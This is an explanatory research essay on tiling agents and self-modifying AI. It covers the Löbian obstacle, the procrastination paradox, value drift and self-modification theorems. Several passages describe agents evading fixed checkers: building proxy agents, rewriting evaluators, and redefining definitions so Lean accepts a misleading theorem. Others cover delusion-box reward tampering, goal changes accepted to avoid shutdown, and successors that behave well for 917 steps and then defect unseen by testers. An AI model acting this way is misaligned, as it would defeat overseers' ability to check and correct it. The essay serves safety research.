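If designers relaxed the external test, perhaps by allowing any action with no obvious danger, the strict checks on internal changes would protect very little. The agent could build a version of itself that those checks forbid as a separate system, like the proxy agents that Omohundro imagined.

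The internal test has its own gap, because it doesn't check how a rewrite affects the surroundings. Computation uses power and gives off heat and radio waves, and Bird and Layzell's evolved oscillator worked only because its circuit picked up outside signals. A rewrite could pass the test even if running its code happened to trigger the lock on the safe, as long as the new version acted only on proofs.

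New hardware is hard to classify. A processor is part of the environment until it runs the agent's code, when it becomes part of the agent. If plugging it in counts as an external action, the agent has to prove that everything it later does with the processor achieves the goal. If plugging it in counts as internal, the agent's boundary expands to include an object that was outside it, and designers need a rule for which other objects the agent can absorb. The same question applies to a rented server or a person who follows the agent's written instructions.

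*Embedded Agency* (2019), a research overview, traces such problems to the agent being part of its environment. It describes an agent called Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as her environment and so cannot treat herself as an indivisible atom. Because the environment contains her, improving herself is one of the ways she can change it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff drew a similar conclusion, which they called the naturalistic principle. An agent should think of itself as part of the world, and should judge a change to itself by its consequences, as it would any other action. Suggester-verifier agents already do this. The drawback is that the Löbian obstacle returns in full, because every action now has to meet the test that used to apply only to external ones.

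### A fixed goal that other code can reinterpret

Designers might prefer to fix the goal and let everything else change. This protects less than a fixed checker does, because a checker sits between the agent and its motors, whereas a goal is only data. If the code that chooses actions stops reading the goal, the goal will have no effect, even though it stays the same through every rewrite.

One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* proposed fixing more than the goal. The agent's code for thinking and for making decisions would be fixed, with the goal written into the decision code, and only its database of beliefs could change. The commenter pointed out a problem with this design: the goal makes sense only in light of certain beliefs, and those can change. An agent might keep the goal "the safe stays shut" word for word but come to believe that "the safe" refers to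 a different box.

A simple version of this problem occurs in proof checkers. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that two lines of code are enough to make Lean accept the theorem "1 + 0 = 0". The first line redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication. The second states the theorem, which is now true, since 1 × 0 is 0. The kernel has checked the proof correctly, and Lean's official tools report no problem, but a person who reads only the theorem will be misled.

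In mathematics, the remedy is to fix the definitions along with the checker. Another project on Reservoir controls which definitions a submitted file may change, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. This works because a theorem depends on a limited set of definitions that people can inspect. Fixing the definitions is much harder for a goal about the physical world, because an agent recognises a safe using everything it has learned about safes, and freezing all of that would stop it from learning.

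The agent must also be unable to change the fixed part. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers programs that can rewrite any part of their own source code, and concludes that a safety rule written into that code is never unconditionally secure. An evaluator that vetoes changes to the rule does not help, because the program can rewrite the evaluator too. Protection has to come from outside the program, for example from hardware or a surrounding program that the agent cannot alter.

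### Settings where the boundary holds

Some systems already have such a surrounding program. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that work inside a fixed runtime and rewrite their own tools and methods for proving theorems. An agent starts with a single attempt at each proof and no way to repair a failure, so any better strategy has to come from its own rewrites. A rewritten agent must first pass basic tests to confirm that its code runs. The runtime then rechecks its proofs with a trusted copy of Lean and ignores the agent's reports of what it has solved.

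This boundary is easy to draw because the runtime needs only a proof from the agent, and Lean can check a proof without any information about the program that wrote it. The guarantee therefore covers only the proof. However the agents change, they cannot get credit for a false proof of the stated theorem, provided that the statement itself is protected from tricks like Rute's. Lean does not check what else their code does while it runs, so limiting that depends on how well the runtime confines the code.

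Keeping a part fixed also limits what the agent can do. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example, a program built as a tree of AND and OR operations. Repairs may change any AND to an OR, or the reverse, except for an AND at the top. The correct program should return 1 if all the inputs on the left are 1 or all the inputs on the right are 1. Suppose the left inputs are 1 and the right inputs are 0. The right branch gives 0 whatever its operations are, so the AND at the top returns 0 when the answer should be 1. The paper notes that this argument would fail if repairs could also insert negations or constants, or rewire the tree.

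*Hyperagents* (2026) similarly criticizes the Darwin Gödel Machine for relying on a fixed, handmade mechanism to produce its self-improvement instructions. *Hyperagents* calls this a bottleneck and makes the mechanism editable. Adding a higher-level system to improve the mechanism would not solve the problem, because that system would then be fixed.

But a mechanism that proposes changes is different from a rule that accepts them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, points out that an improvement program can be editable even if some of the surrounding evaluation or acceptance rules are not. To prove safety, designers need to fix only the acceptance rule and whatever gives it its meaning. They can leave the proposals entirely open, as in climber.

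An acceptance rule will miss some improvements whether or not it is fixed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, without limits on the programs, no checker that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof uses much the same trick as the program q that no reliable checker could certify. The result also holds for checkers that decide partly at random and have a bounded error rate. If each evaluation has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite and known, the checker can try them all.

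It is less clear whether a fixed part would be enough for a very capable AI. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about research on tiling agents, suggested it might be enough for a powerful system without unlimited self-improvement. People would fix the top level of the learning algorithm and let the AI become capable within it. The commenter hoped this would make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI would behave well, and would avoid the extra difficulty of the Löbian obstacle.

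A researcher on tiling agents replied that the learning algorithm might produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement, and that nobody knows how to rule this out without understanding what the system has learned. The commenter answered that a good enough guarantee would already mean that any such agent was too confined to improve itself. That may be right, but it makes the guarantee much harder to get. People would have to prove that the fixed level controls everything the system might learn, not only that the level itself never changes.

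## Staying safe at every step and reaching a goal in the end

A fixed checker can keep a safe shut through any number of rewrites, but an agent that never acts can also keep it shut. People who build an agent usually want it to achieve something too, such as finding a cure or pressing the button that starts a machine. Induction over successors works much less well for goals like these.

### Safety and liveness

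Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) treats each run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. The two kinds of property differ in what the beginning of a run can show:

- If a run violates a safety property, it does so by some finite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. If the safe opens on Tuesday, "the safe is always shut" is false whatever happens on Wednesday.
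- No finite step violates a liveness property, because every beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. If nobody has pressed the button in a million years, somebody still might tomorrow.

In 1985, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this distinction precise and showed that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the agent presses the button without ever opening the safe" combines never opening the safe, a safety property, with eventually pressing the button, a liveness property.

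Induction suits safety properties because any violation happens at a particular step. Suppose the safe opened at step 4,012. The agent in charge at that step is finitely many generations from the first, so by induction it satisfies the invariant. Agents that satisfy the invariant don't open the safe, so it can't have opened at that step.

The same method doesn't prove that the button will be pressed. Suppose the first agent in a line can press the button or leave it to a successor that can, and every agent passes this property on. Induction then proves that all of them have the property, but each could still leave the button to its successor, so that no agent ever presses it.

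A proof that something eventually happens needs a quantity that cannot fall forever. Suppose each agent has a counter, and must either press the button or build a successor with a lower counter. If the first agent's counter is at 7, the job can be passed on at most seven times before an agent has to press the button. This also works when agents choose their successors, as long as the acceptance rule only allows successors with lower counters.

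### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. We can treat the unchanged agent as its own successor.

The agent considers what would happen if it waited. Its successor would either press the button or have an argument that someone will press it later. In both cases someone presses the button, so the agent concludes that it can wait.

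The successor has the same code and faces the same situation, so it also waits. Every agent after it does the same, and no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do their work later.

They also give a formal version for a suggester-verifier agent, which takes a default action unless its suggester supplies a valid proof that another action is at least as good. There is only one possible observation, o. Action 1 presses the button, action 0 waits, and the default is action 1. Pressing has an expected utility of 1, so EU(o, 1) = 1. Waiting is worth whatever the successor's action is worth:

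EU(o, 0) = EU(o, π(o)),

where π(o) is the action that the agent's own policy picks. To justify waiting, the suggester has to prove in T that EU(o, 0) ≥ EU(o, 1), which means that EU(o, 0) ≥ 1. The proof goes like this:

1. The successor will either take the default action or take some action a for which T proves EU(o, a) ≥ 1.
2. If it takes the default action, it presses the button, which is worth 1.
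3. If T proves EU(o, a) ≥ 1, then EU(o, a) ≥ 1.
4. So the successor's action is worth at least 1 in either case.
5. So EU(o, 0) ≥ 1.

Line 1 comes from the successor's code. Line 3 uses full self-trust, since it is an instance of the soundness schema for the agent's own theory. If T contains that schema, the verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits.

The formula for the value of waiting can allow a false conclusion. If the agent's policy is to wait, π(o) is 0, and the formula becomes EU(o, 0) = EU(o, 0), which every number satisfies. The true value is 0, because nobody ever presses the button, but the formula also allows 1.

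A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, but the paradox can also arise without inconsistency. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, regardless of how the agent works. Herreshoff's sequence of theories, which Fallenstein describes as consistent but unsound, leads to the same endless waiting.

### Justification without a base case

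A commenter on the forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* located the error in the claim that the next agent or a later one will press the button. The agents have an inductive step for this claim but no base case. Each agent is right that waiting will get the button pressed if its successor gets it pressed, but no agent has established that its successor will do so.

The safety proofs start from the first agent, which people can inspect, and each later agent gets its guarantee from its parent. In the paradox, by contrast, each agent's decision is justified only if the next agent's is, so an argument justifying them would have to start from a last agent, which doesn't exist in this sequence.

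The earlier definition of a "good" agent was also circular, but that caused no problem. A good agent acts safely and may build only good agents, and the right reading took the good agents to be the largest set that fits this definition. Now call an agent "effective" if it presses the button or leaves it to an effective agent. The largest set that fits this definition includes an endless line of agents that all wait, since each leaves the button to another agent in the set. People want the smallest set here, which contains the agents that press the button, the agents that leave it to those, and so on, so that every chain ends with a press. The procrastinating agent has in effect shown only that it belongs to the largest set, but it acts as if it belonged to the smallest.

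The commenter added that the paradox can arise only if the line of successors can go on forever. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a relation between parent and successor that cannot continue forever, some agent eventually presses the button. But a finite universe helps only if the agents take its end into account, because agents that assume there will always be another step could wait until it is too late to press the button.

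Theories that get weaker from parent to successor have the required limit on the number of rewrites. A comment on *Relating modal polymorphism to PA with soundness* points out that a finite descending chain of theories cannot produce the paradox. In the line that counts down from T7, the agent with T0 cannot justify leaving the button to a successor, so it takes the default action and presses it. That limit was a serious drawback when the goal was to stay safe forever, but here it gets the button pressed.

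### How the Löbian obstacle prevents procrastination

If T is ZFC, line 3 of the proof is missing, so the suggester cannot use the argument to justify waiting. The agent then takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox.

Assuming that ZFC is sound, an outsider can show that no other proof in ZFC would make the agent wait either. If the agent did wait, every later agent would be in the same position and would also wait, so waiting would be worth 0. But the agent waits only if ZFC proves that waiting is worth at least 1, which would be false, so a sound theory cannot prove it.

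The good result depends on the default. If the default were to wait, an agent without an accepted proof would wait forever. Its suggester could easily prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting, since no utility exceeds 1, but it isn't required to suggest pressing.

The same gap in the agent's reasoning blocks both harmless rewrites and endless delay. Simply giving the agent more trust in its successor allows both. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the paradox of endless delay.

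### Deadlines

The simplest remedy is to set a deadline. "Someone presses the button within 100 steps" is a safety property, because a failure can be detected at step 100. The agent in charge at the last step cannot leave the button to a successor, so the argument for waiting fails at that step.

However, someone has to choose the number, and proving that a task will be finished by a given step is often harder than proving that it will be finished eventually. For example, a person may know that they will find a book by searching a finite library without knowing how long the search will take.

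Rewording the goal doesn't help if it still has no deadline. The designers might ask for a step at which someone presses the button for the first time. The parent can still reason that its successor will achieve this, add one to the step number, and wait.

### Discounted utility

An agent can also treat the far future as less important. Suppose each step t has a weight γₜ (gamma), the weights have a finite total, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

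For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Let the reward be 0 until someone presses the button and 1 at every step from then on. Pressing at once is worth 1. Suppose an agent waits because of a proof that waiting is worth at least 0.1. If nobody has pressed the button after four steps, the agent has received nothing and all the later steps together can add at most 1/16, or 0.0625, so the claim is refuted. No finite number of steps without a press could refute the claim that someone will press the button eventually.

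Fallenstein and Soares apply this to the target theorem. Let EU(o, a, t) be the expected reward at step t if the agent now takes action a. The suggester has to prove that a is at least as good as the default f(o):

Σ γₜ·EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ·EU(o, f(o), t),

where both sums run over all future steps. This is equivalent to a claim about finite stretches of time. For all numbers m and n,

(sum for a up to step m) + (total weight after step m) ≥ (sum for f(o) up to step n).

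On the left side, a gets the maximum reward at every step after m, and on the right side, the default gets nothing after n. These adjustments only make the inequality easier to satisfy, so if the target theorem is true, the inequality holds for every m and n. If the theorem is false, a falls short of the default by some amount, and when m and n are large enough, the adjustments are smaller than that amount and the inequality fails.

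If the weights, their total and the rewards are computable rational numbers, a computer can check the inequality for any particular m and n, because the total weight after step m is the overall total minus the weights up to m. The target theorem then has the form "for all numbers, a checkable property holds", which is the form for which the sound sequence of theories lets a parent trust its successor's proofs. An agent can therefore approve an unlimited series of rewrites without running into the paradox.

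Shrinking rewards alone don't make an agent trust its successors. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* illustrates this with an endless line of agents, numbered from 0. ("Löbstacle" is a nickname for the Löbian obstacle.) Each agent can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or continue. Agent n gets 1/2ⁿ for continuing, plus whatever the next agent's choice is worth. If they all continue, the first gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so they all should.

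Each agent goes through a list that pairs actions with utilities, and takes the first action that PA proves yields at least the listed utility. Suppose PA can prove that every agent's list starts with continuing, paired with slightly less than the full payoff. If PA proved that all the agents continue, each agent would find a proof for the first item on its list, so they would all continue. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they all continue.

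The result is fragile. Suppose one agent's list starts with exploding, paired with a utility better than −10. The agent will not explode, because exploding yields −10. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that exploding yields the better utility, and the agent would explode. PA cannot rule this out, so the previous agent cannot prove that continuing is worthwhile, and it quits if its list includes a suitable utility. The post concludes that such arguments are not a robust foundation for trust.

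### What parametric polymorphism achieves

Parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox without discounting. It uses the theory Tκ, in which a proof of a statement about κ yields only the same statement about κ − 1. For example, each agent might need a proof in Tκ that someone will press the button within κ steps, where κ = 0 means now.

A parent that wants to wait can show that waiting works if κ > 0. Its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it within κ steps. From that proof, the parent can infer that someone will press the button within κ − 1 steps of the successor's turn, which is within κ steps of now. But if κ = 0, someone has to press the button now, so waiting fails. Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0, so the parent cannot justify waiting and presses the button.

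In the example of the safe, there was nothing to prove when κ = 0. Here, κ = 0 is the missing base case, and the agent must handle it without relying on its successor. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* thought the approach was on the right track for a similar reason. The commenter wanted some particular version of the agent to have verified each decision, "rather than passing the buck".

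The method restricts the goals an agent can have. In the discussion under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a MIRI researcher said that designers must divide the agent's goal into separate time steps, and that the agent doesn't care what happens after step κ. The researcher reported that Fallenstein had a stronger version that uses ordinals. This version can express goals such as doing something eventually, and it gives the agent some time before it must choose a deadline. Some goals remain hard to express, for reasons closely related to the paradox.

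The post's author had tried to lift the restriction by removing κ from the goal, so that an agent could approve copies of itself whatever the goal was. The researcher guessed that such an agent would procrastinate, and the author agreed. The author's remedy was to allow only goals whose failure shows at some finite step. In one example, the agent must output m² + 1 at every step m, or else output 0 the first time it departs from this pattern. Any failure shows at the first departure, and outputting 0 is always available as a fallback. (The author later found an error in the post's extension to ordinals, but not in the earlier version that this discussion concerned.)

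### Reflective oracles and the distant future

The paradox also affects agents that don't use proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that can be asked whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers one agent for each of infinitely many time steps. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Let pᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later one presses. Agent i must press if pᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may press or not if pᵢ₊₁ is 1.

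Suppose some pᵢ is below 1. Then pᵢ₊₁ is also below 1, because a press by a later agent would count towards pᵢ as well. Agent i must then press, which makes pᵢ equal to 1. This contradicts the assumption, so every pᵢ is 1, and every agent is free to wait. If they all wait, the only condition is that pᵢ = pᵢ₊₁ for every i, and the value 1 satisfies it. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent with each other even though it predicts a press that never happens. They would be equally consistent if every agent pressed. Paul Christiano's probabilistic logic, from which researchers derived reflective oracles, has a similar weakness.

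Fallenstein suggested requiring utility to be a continuous function of the agents' actions, so that sufficiently late actions make little difference. For example, suppose a press is worth 1 now and its value halves with each step of delay. Let Vᵢ be the value that agent i expects. If everyone waits, Vᵢ is half of Vᵢ₊₁, a quarter of Vᵢ₊₂ and so on. No value exceeds 1, so Vᵢ is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n and must be 0. The oracle can therefore no longer return a value of 1 for endless waiting. Pressing is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so each agent presses.

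One participant in the discussion doubted that this was a problem to solve, because infinite buck-passing did not seem possible in real life and many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems. The participant's best argument for caring was that people see at once that they have to press the button, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to capture how people reason. Another participant answered that researchers want an endless sequence of AIs in which each trusts the next, and that the obvious ways of getting one produce false proofs that someone will press the button. That seems to me the better reason to care, because a designer who wants no limit on the number of rewrites is already working in the infinite setting.

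The second participant was unsure about continuity, and asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died could last long enough to be almost as good as one that existed forever. If the utility function is continuous, some finite length of time is always long enough. Anyone who thinks extinction is a great loss however late it comes therefore has to reject continuity.

Rejecting continuity need not bring back the procrastination paradox. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that utility only has to be semicontinuous, which is roughly half of continuity. If a history is worth less than some amount, a finite part of it must already show this. The utility function "1 if civilisation lasts forever, 0 if it ever ends" meets this condition, because an extinction happens at some particular time. The function "1 if someone ever presses the button, 0 otherwise"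 does not, because no finite part of a history without a press shows that it is worth less than 1. An agent can therefore give full weight to survival in the far future, but a goal that may be achieved at any time still needs a deadline or a discount.

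## What counts as preserving values, and whether the agent would choose it

A deadline or a discount changes an agent's goal before the agent starts, and people choose the change. A line of agents might also change its goal along the way without anyone intending it. Whether an induction over successors rules this out depends on what "the successor keeps its parent's values" means, and there are at least three possibilities:

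- The successor has an exact copy of the parent's goal.
- The successor's actions will ensure that some condition G holds, whatever the successor is aiming at.
- The successor's values are close to the original ones.

Let G be the goal "the safe stays shut". A clumsy successor could have an exact copy of this goal and still knock the safe open. A successor that has no arms and only wants to count stars guarantees G without having it as a goal. A successor that dislikes an open safe almost as much as its parent did has a similar goal but not an exact copy, and it may accept a small risk that its parent would have refused.

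Informal descriptions of the problem don't specify what counts as preserving values. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how an agent can trust that its successors will have "similar" goals. *Seeking Collaborators* defines tiling for any set of properties. The set tiles if no self-modification will change the properties when parent and successor both have them.

Exact copying suits induction because if every successor has the same goal as its parent, every agent in the line has the first agent's goal. But as with any fixed goal, the wording can stay the same while its meaning changes. Most research on proofs uses a guarantee about G instead.

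### Barnacles

Suppose a parent builds a successor only if it can prove that G, "the safe stays shut", will hold. One possible successor takes an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves both G and B, where B is "the lights in the building stay off". "G and B" implies G, so if the parent can trust the successor's proofs at all, it can prove that this successor keeps the safe shut. The parent would therefore accept the successor, even though nobody asked for B.

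The new requirement is permanent, because this successor will build only agents that it can prove will achieve both G and B. One of those agents may add a third requirement, C, and its successors will then have to satisfy all three. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents called these accumulating requirements barnacles, after the shellfish that build up on a ship's hull.

The induction is still valid, since the safe stays shut in every generation. But if G covers only part of what people care about, a barnacle can do great harm without violating G. Even if G covers everything that matters, barnacles reduce what the agents can do. Eventually no useful action may satisfy the whole list, and the agents will then do nothing, which also keeps the safe shut.

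A parent could prevent this by also requiring a proof in the other direction, that the successor will accept every action the parent would accept. A successor with the same test meets this requirement easily. But the parent must then reject a harmless rewording of the test if it cannot prove that the two versions are equivalent.

### Small differences add up

Exact copying may be too strict for an agent that learns, so designers might require only that each successor's values be similar to its parent's. This does not work as an inductive invariant because similarity, unlike sameness, is not transitive. Each successor's values can be similar to its parent's while later successors' values are no longer similar to the original agent's.

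Suppose we can measure the distance between two sets of values, and each successor's values may differ from its parent's by at most 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the latest agent's values can be 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 away from the original ones, although no parent built a successor that differed noticeably from itself. If the changes went in random directions along a single scale, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical distance would be about 0.3. But a worst-case guarantee cannot assume the changes are random, and any steady pressure on the agents would push the changes in one direction.

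Now suppose that each step also shrinks the existing deviation to 0.9 of its size before adding a new change of at most 0.01. Let dₙ be the distance between the values of version n and those of version 0. Then

dₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.9·dₙ + 0.01.

The distance starts at 0 and is at most 0.01 after one step, 0.019 after two and 0.0271 after three. It never reaches 0.1, because if dₙ is below 0.1, dₙ₊₁ is below 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. Being less than 0.1 from the original values is therefore an inductive invariant, and it holds whichever successors the agents choose within these limits.

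To shrink the deviation, an agent has to know how its values differ from the original ones, so every generation needs a reliable record of the originals. With such a record, the designers could use a simpler rule and reject any successor more than 0.1 from version 0. Both rules also need a measure of distance that reflects what people care about, because two sets of values can agree on almost every question and still disagree about whether to open the safe.

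### Metagoals that shrink each change

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed giving the agent a goal about its own goals. He doubted that designers could rely on fixed parts, because an advanced system might work around them, or bribe or persuade someone to change them. His metagoal directs the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last. If G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t, and N is the time between checks, the requirement is

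d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t − N)),

where d measures distance and c is a number below 1.

With c = 0.9 and a first change of 0.01, the total change is less than 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.1. This is the same limit as before, but for a different reason. Goertzel's condition compares each change only with the previous change, not with the original goals, so it doesn't require later changes to bring the goals back toward the original ones. If the first change is 5, the total can approach 50.

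In the simplest version, the system cannot modify the metagoal or the measure of distance. Later versions allow both to change, as long as those changes shrink too. Goertzel describes his arguments as semi-formal and does not aim for absolute guarantees. He lists seven ways they could fail:

- The system puts too little effort into the metagoal.
- Random disturbances outpace the shrinking.
- Rare events cause very large changes.
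- The measure of distance misses something important.
- The system's behaviour changes in sudden jumps.
- The system has several stable states and moves between them.
- Self-modifications outside the metagoal's scope gradually weaken it.

The second is especially serious because Goertzel expects disturbances to keep the changes from shrinking to zero, so they settle at a small, steady size. If that size is 0.01, the worst-case total change after 1,000 steps is again 10.

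His argument for long-run stability has another problem. He reasons that two copies of the system that start in different states will, on average, become more alike. A standard theorem then implies that the system settles into the same stable pattern from every starting point. A system with good goals and a system with bad goals would therefore end up alike, so this stability would not mean that the system had preserved its initial goals. The metagoal also does not seem to imply this convergence, because two systems whose goals hardly change can stay as far apart as they began.

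Goertzel also describes "moderated goal evolution", in which the system tries to keep the change in its goals during each interval within a chosen limit. He sees continued change as part of any open-ended intelligence. Such a limit does not guarantee that the original values are preserved, because small changes can add up, as in the first calculation. A limit of 0.01 per interval allows a total change of 10 over 1,000 intervals.

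### Why an agent would protect its goals

All these rules restrict the successors an agent may build. They would matter less if the agent wanted to keep its values anyway, and Omohundro argued that it usually would. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

His reason was that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now, and a successor with different goals would usually do less to achieve those. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists having its utility function changed to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

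The same reasoning allows exceptions. An agent that expects to be shut down may accept new goals if that is the only way to keep running and retain some of its old ones. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* also mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts partly changed goals to avoid destruction. The paper describes such situations as rare and artificial.

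An induction has to cover these cases, however rare they are, because the designers don't know what threats or offers later versions will face. Unless an acceptance rule forbids it, a version under pressure may build a successor that keeps only part of its goals. That successor will protect the reduced goals just as firmly, and may face pressure of its own.

Omohundro also expected almost all systems to protect the parts that measure how well they are doing. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, found that this depends on what the agent values. They studied idealised agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Each agent could use a "delusion box" to replace its inputs from the world with any others it chose.

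Three of the four kinds of agent fail when they have the box. An agent that seeks reward can use it to show itself the maximum reward. An agent with a goal about what it observes can show itself that the goal has been reached, and one that seeks correct predictions can make its inputs perfectly predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge behaves as its designers would expect, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

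Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because with the box it needs nothing else from the world. All of these agents can go wrong without changing their goals, so a proof that every successor has an exact copy of the goal would not rule out the failure.

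### Three ways to judge a future self

Designers could define the goal over the state of the world, as the agent models it, instead of over the agent's inputs. An agent with such a goal gains nothing from false inputs, but it might still rewrite the goal so that false inputs satisfy it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) shows that the agent will not do this if it modifies itself only when the change strictly increases value under its current utility function.

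Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a stronger result and identified the assumptions it needs. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step, then receives an observation. Its total utility is the sum of its rewards, each between 0 and 1, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on, for some γ between 0 and 1. The total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).

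An agent uses a value function to judge how good an action is. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, which differ in the utility function used to evaluate the future and in the policy the agent expects its future actions to follow. In simplified notation, u is the present utility function and u′ the next one, π is the present policy and π′ the next one, V is the value of everything that follows, and E is an average over possible observations.

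- A hedonistic agent maximises E[u′ + γ·V(π)]. It judges its future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent maximises E[u + γ·V(π)]. It judges its future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent maximises E[u + γ·V(π′)]. It judges its future by its present utility function and expects the new policy to act.

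Suppose each agent plays chess by typing moves into a program, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. For the hedonistic agent, this is the best possible move, and afterwards it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. The ignorant agent assumes that it will play equally well after the change, so it has no reason to prefer or avoid the command and could damage itself this way by accident. The realistic agent foresees that a player who is satisfied with any position will win fewer games, so it doesn't type the command.

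The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the first agent's policy is exactly optimal by the realistic value function. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function do not depend on which self-modifications it has made, except through what the agents then do in the world. Under these conditions, every later version chooses actions that are as good, by the first agent's utility function, as those the first agent would have chosen in the same situation.

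The proof is by induction over chosen successors. In the base case, the first policy is optimal by assumption. For the inductive step, suppose the current version chooses optimally, but its chosen successor would act worse than the first policy after some observation. Choosing the first policy instead would be better after that observation and no worse after any other. Since every observation has some chance of occurring, choosing the first policy would have a higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that the current version chooses optimally.

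Hibbard showed that an optimal agent can leave itself unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, even if it breaks ties at random. Their result covers only situations that the agents actually reach, so a later version of an agent may have terrible plans for a situation that its own choices will never bring about.

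The chess agent could also alter the program that reports the score. That would corrupt an input rather than the utility function, and the theorem does not rule it out. A more basic limitation is that the first agent is already perfect: it can work out the consequences of every possible successor, and since thinking uses no resources in the model, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. A guarantee is most needed for agents that rewrite themselves because they are not yet very good at choosing.

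### Agents that optimise imperfectly

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) considered four ways an agent can fall slightly short of perfection and looked for the worst that each could cause. The numbers below assume γ = 0.99, so the most an agent can get is 100.

If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99.

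**Inaccurate beliefs.** The agent's probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε. The bound on the loss is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), or about 99.5 when ε is 0.01. Tětek and colleagues construct an example in which one bad observation ends all future reward. The agent thinks two actions each carry a 1% risk of this at every step, but one is actually safe and the other carries a 2% risk. If it always picks the risky one, it loses about two thirds of the attainable utility.

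An agent is too impatient if it discounts the future more heavily than it should. If it uses a discount factor of 0.98 where 0.99 is correct, it values the first 34 steps at about half of the total, when they are worth about 29%. It may therefore take rewards in those steps and give up all later ones, for a net loss of about 42.

An agent with **imperfect choice** has the correct utility function, beliefs and discount factor, but may choose an option whose expected utility is up to ε below the best. Only this imperfection gets worse over time.

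The first three can be harmful, but the later versions are no worse than the first. For example, an agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimises that function perfectly. By Everitt and colleagues' theorem, it makes no change that is worse by its own standards, so its error stays the same.

With imperfect choice, the agent may pick a successor that will do badly later on. A loss of δ (delta) at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹·δ at step 1, because of discounting. The first agent tolerates a loss of ε, so it may accept any successor for which γᵗ⁻¹·δ is at most ε. The loss at step t, as measured by people living at step t, can therefore be as large as

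ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.027 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. After 917 steps it reaches 100, which is everything.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come very close to this limit. In their example, one action is worth 1 at every step and the other is worth 0. The agent's versions take the good action for 917 steps and then take the bad one forever. Measured from the first step, this plan loses less than 0.01. A tester could watch the first 900 steps and see no sign of the switch.

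Unlike in the drift calculation, errors don't have to accumulate from step to step. The first agent's single allowance of 0.01 is enough to permit a distant disaster, because discounting gives that disaster so little weight. Heavier discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.9, an agent can lose everything after 66 steps and stay within the allowance. Discounting was one of the remedies for the procrastination paradox, so designers who use it to get the button pressed take on this problem instead.

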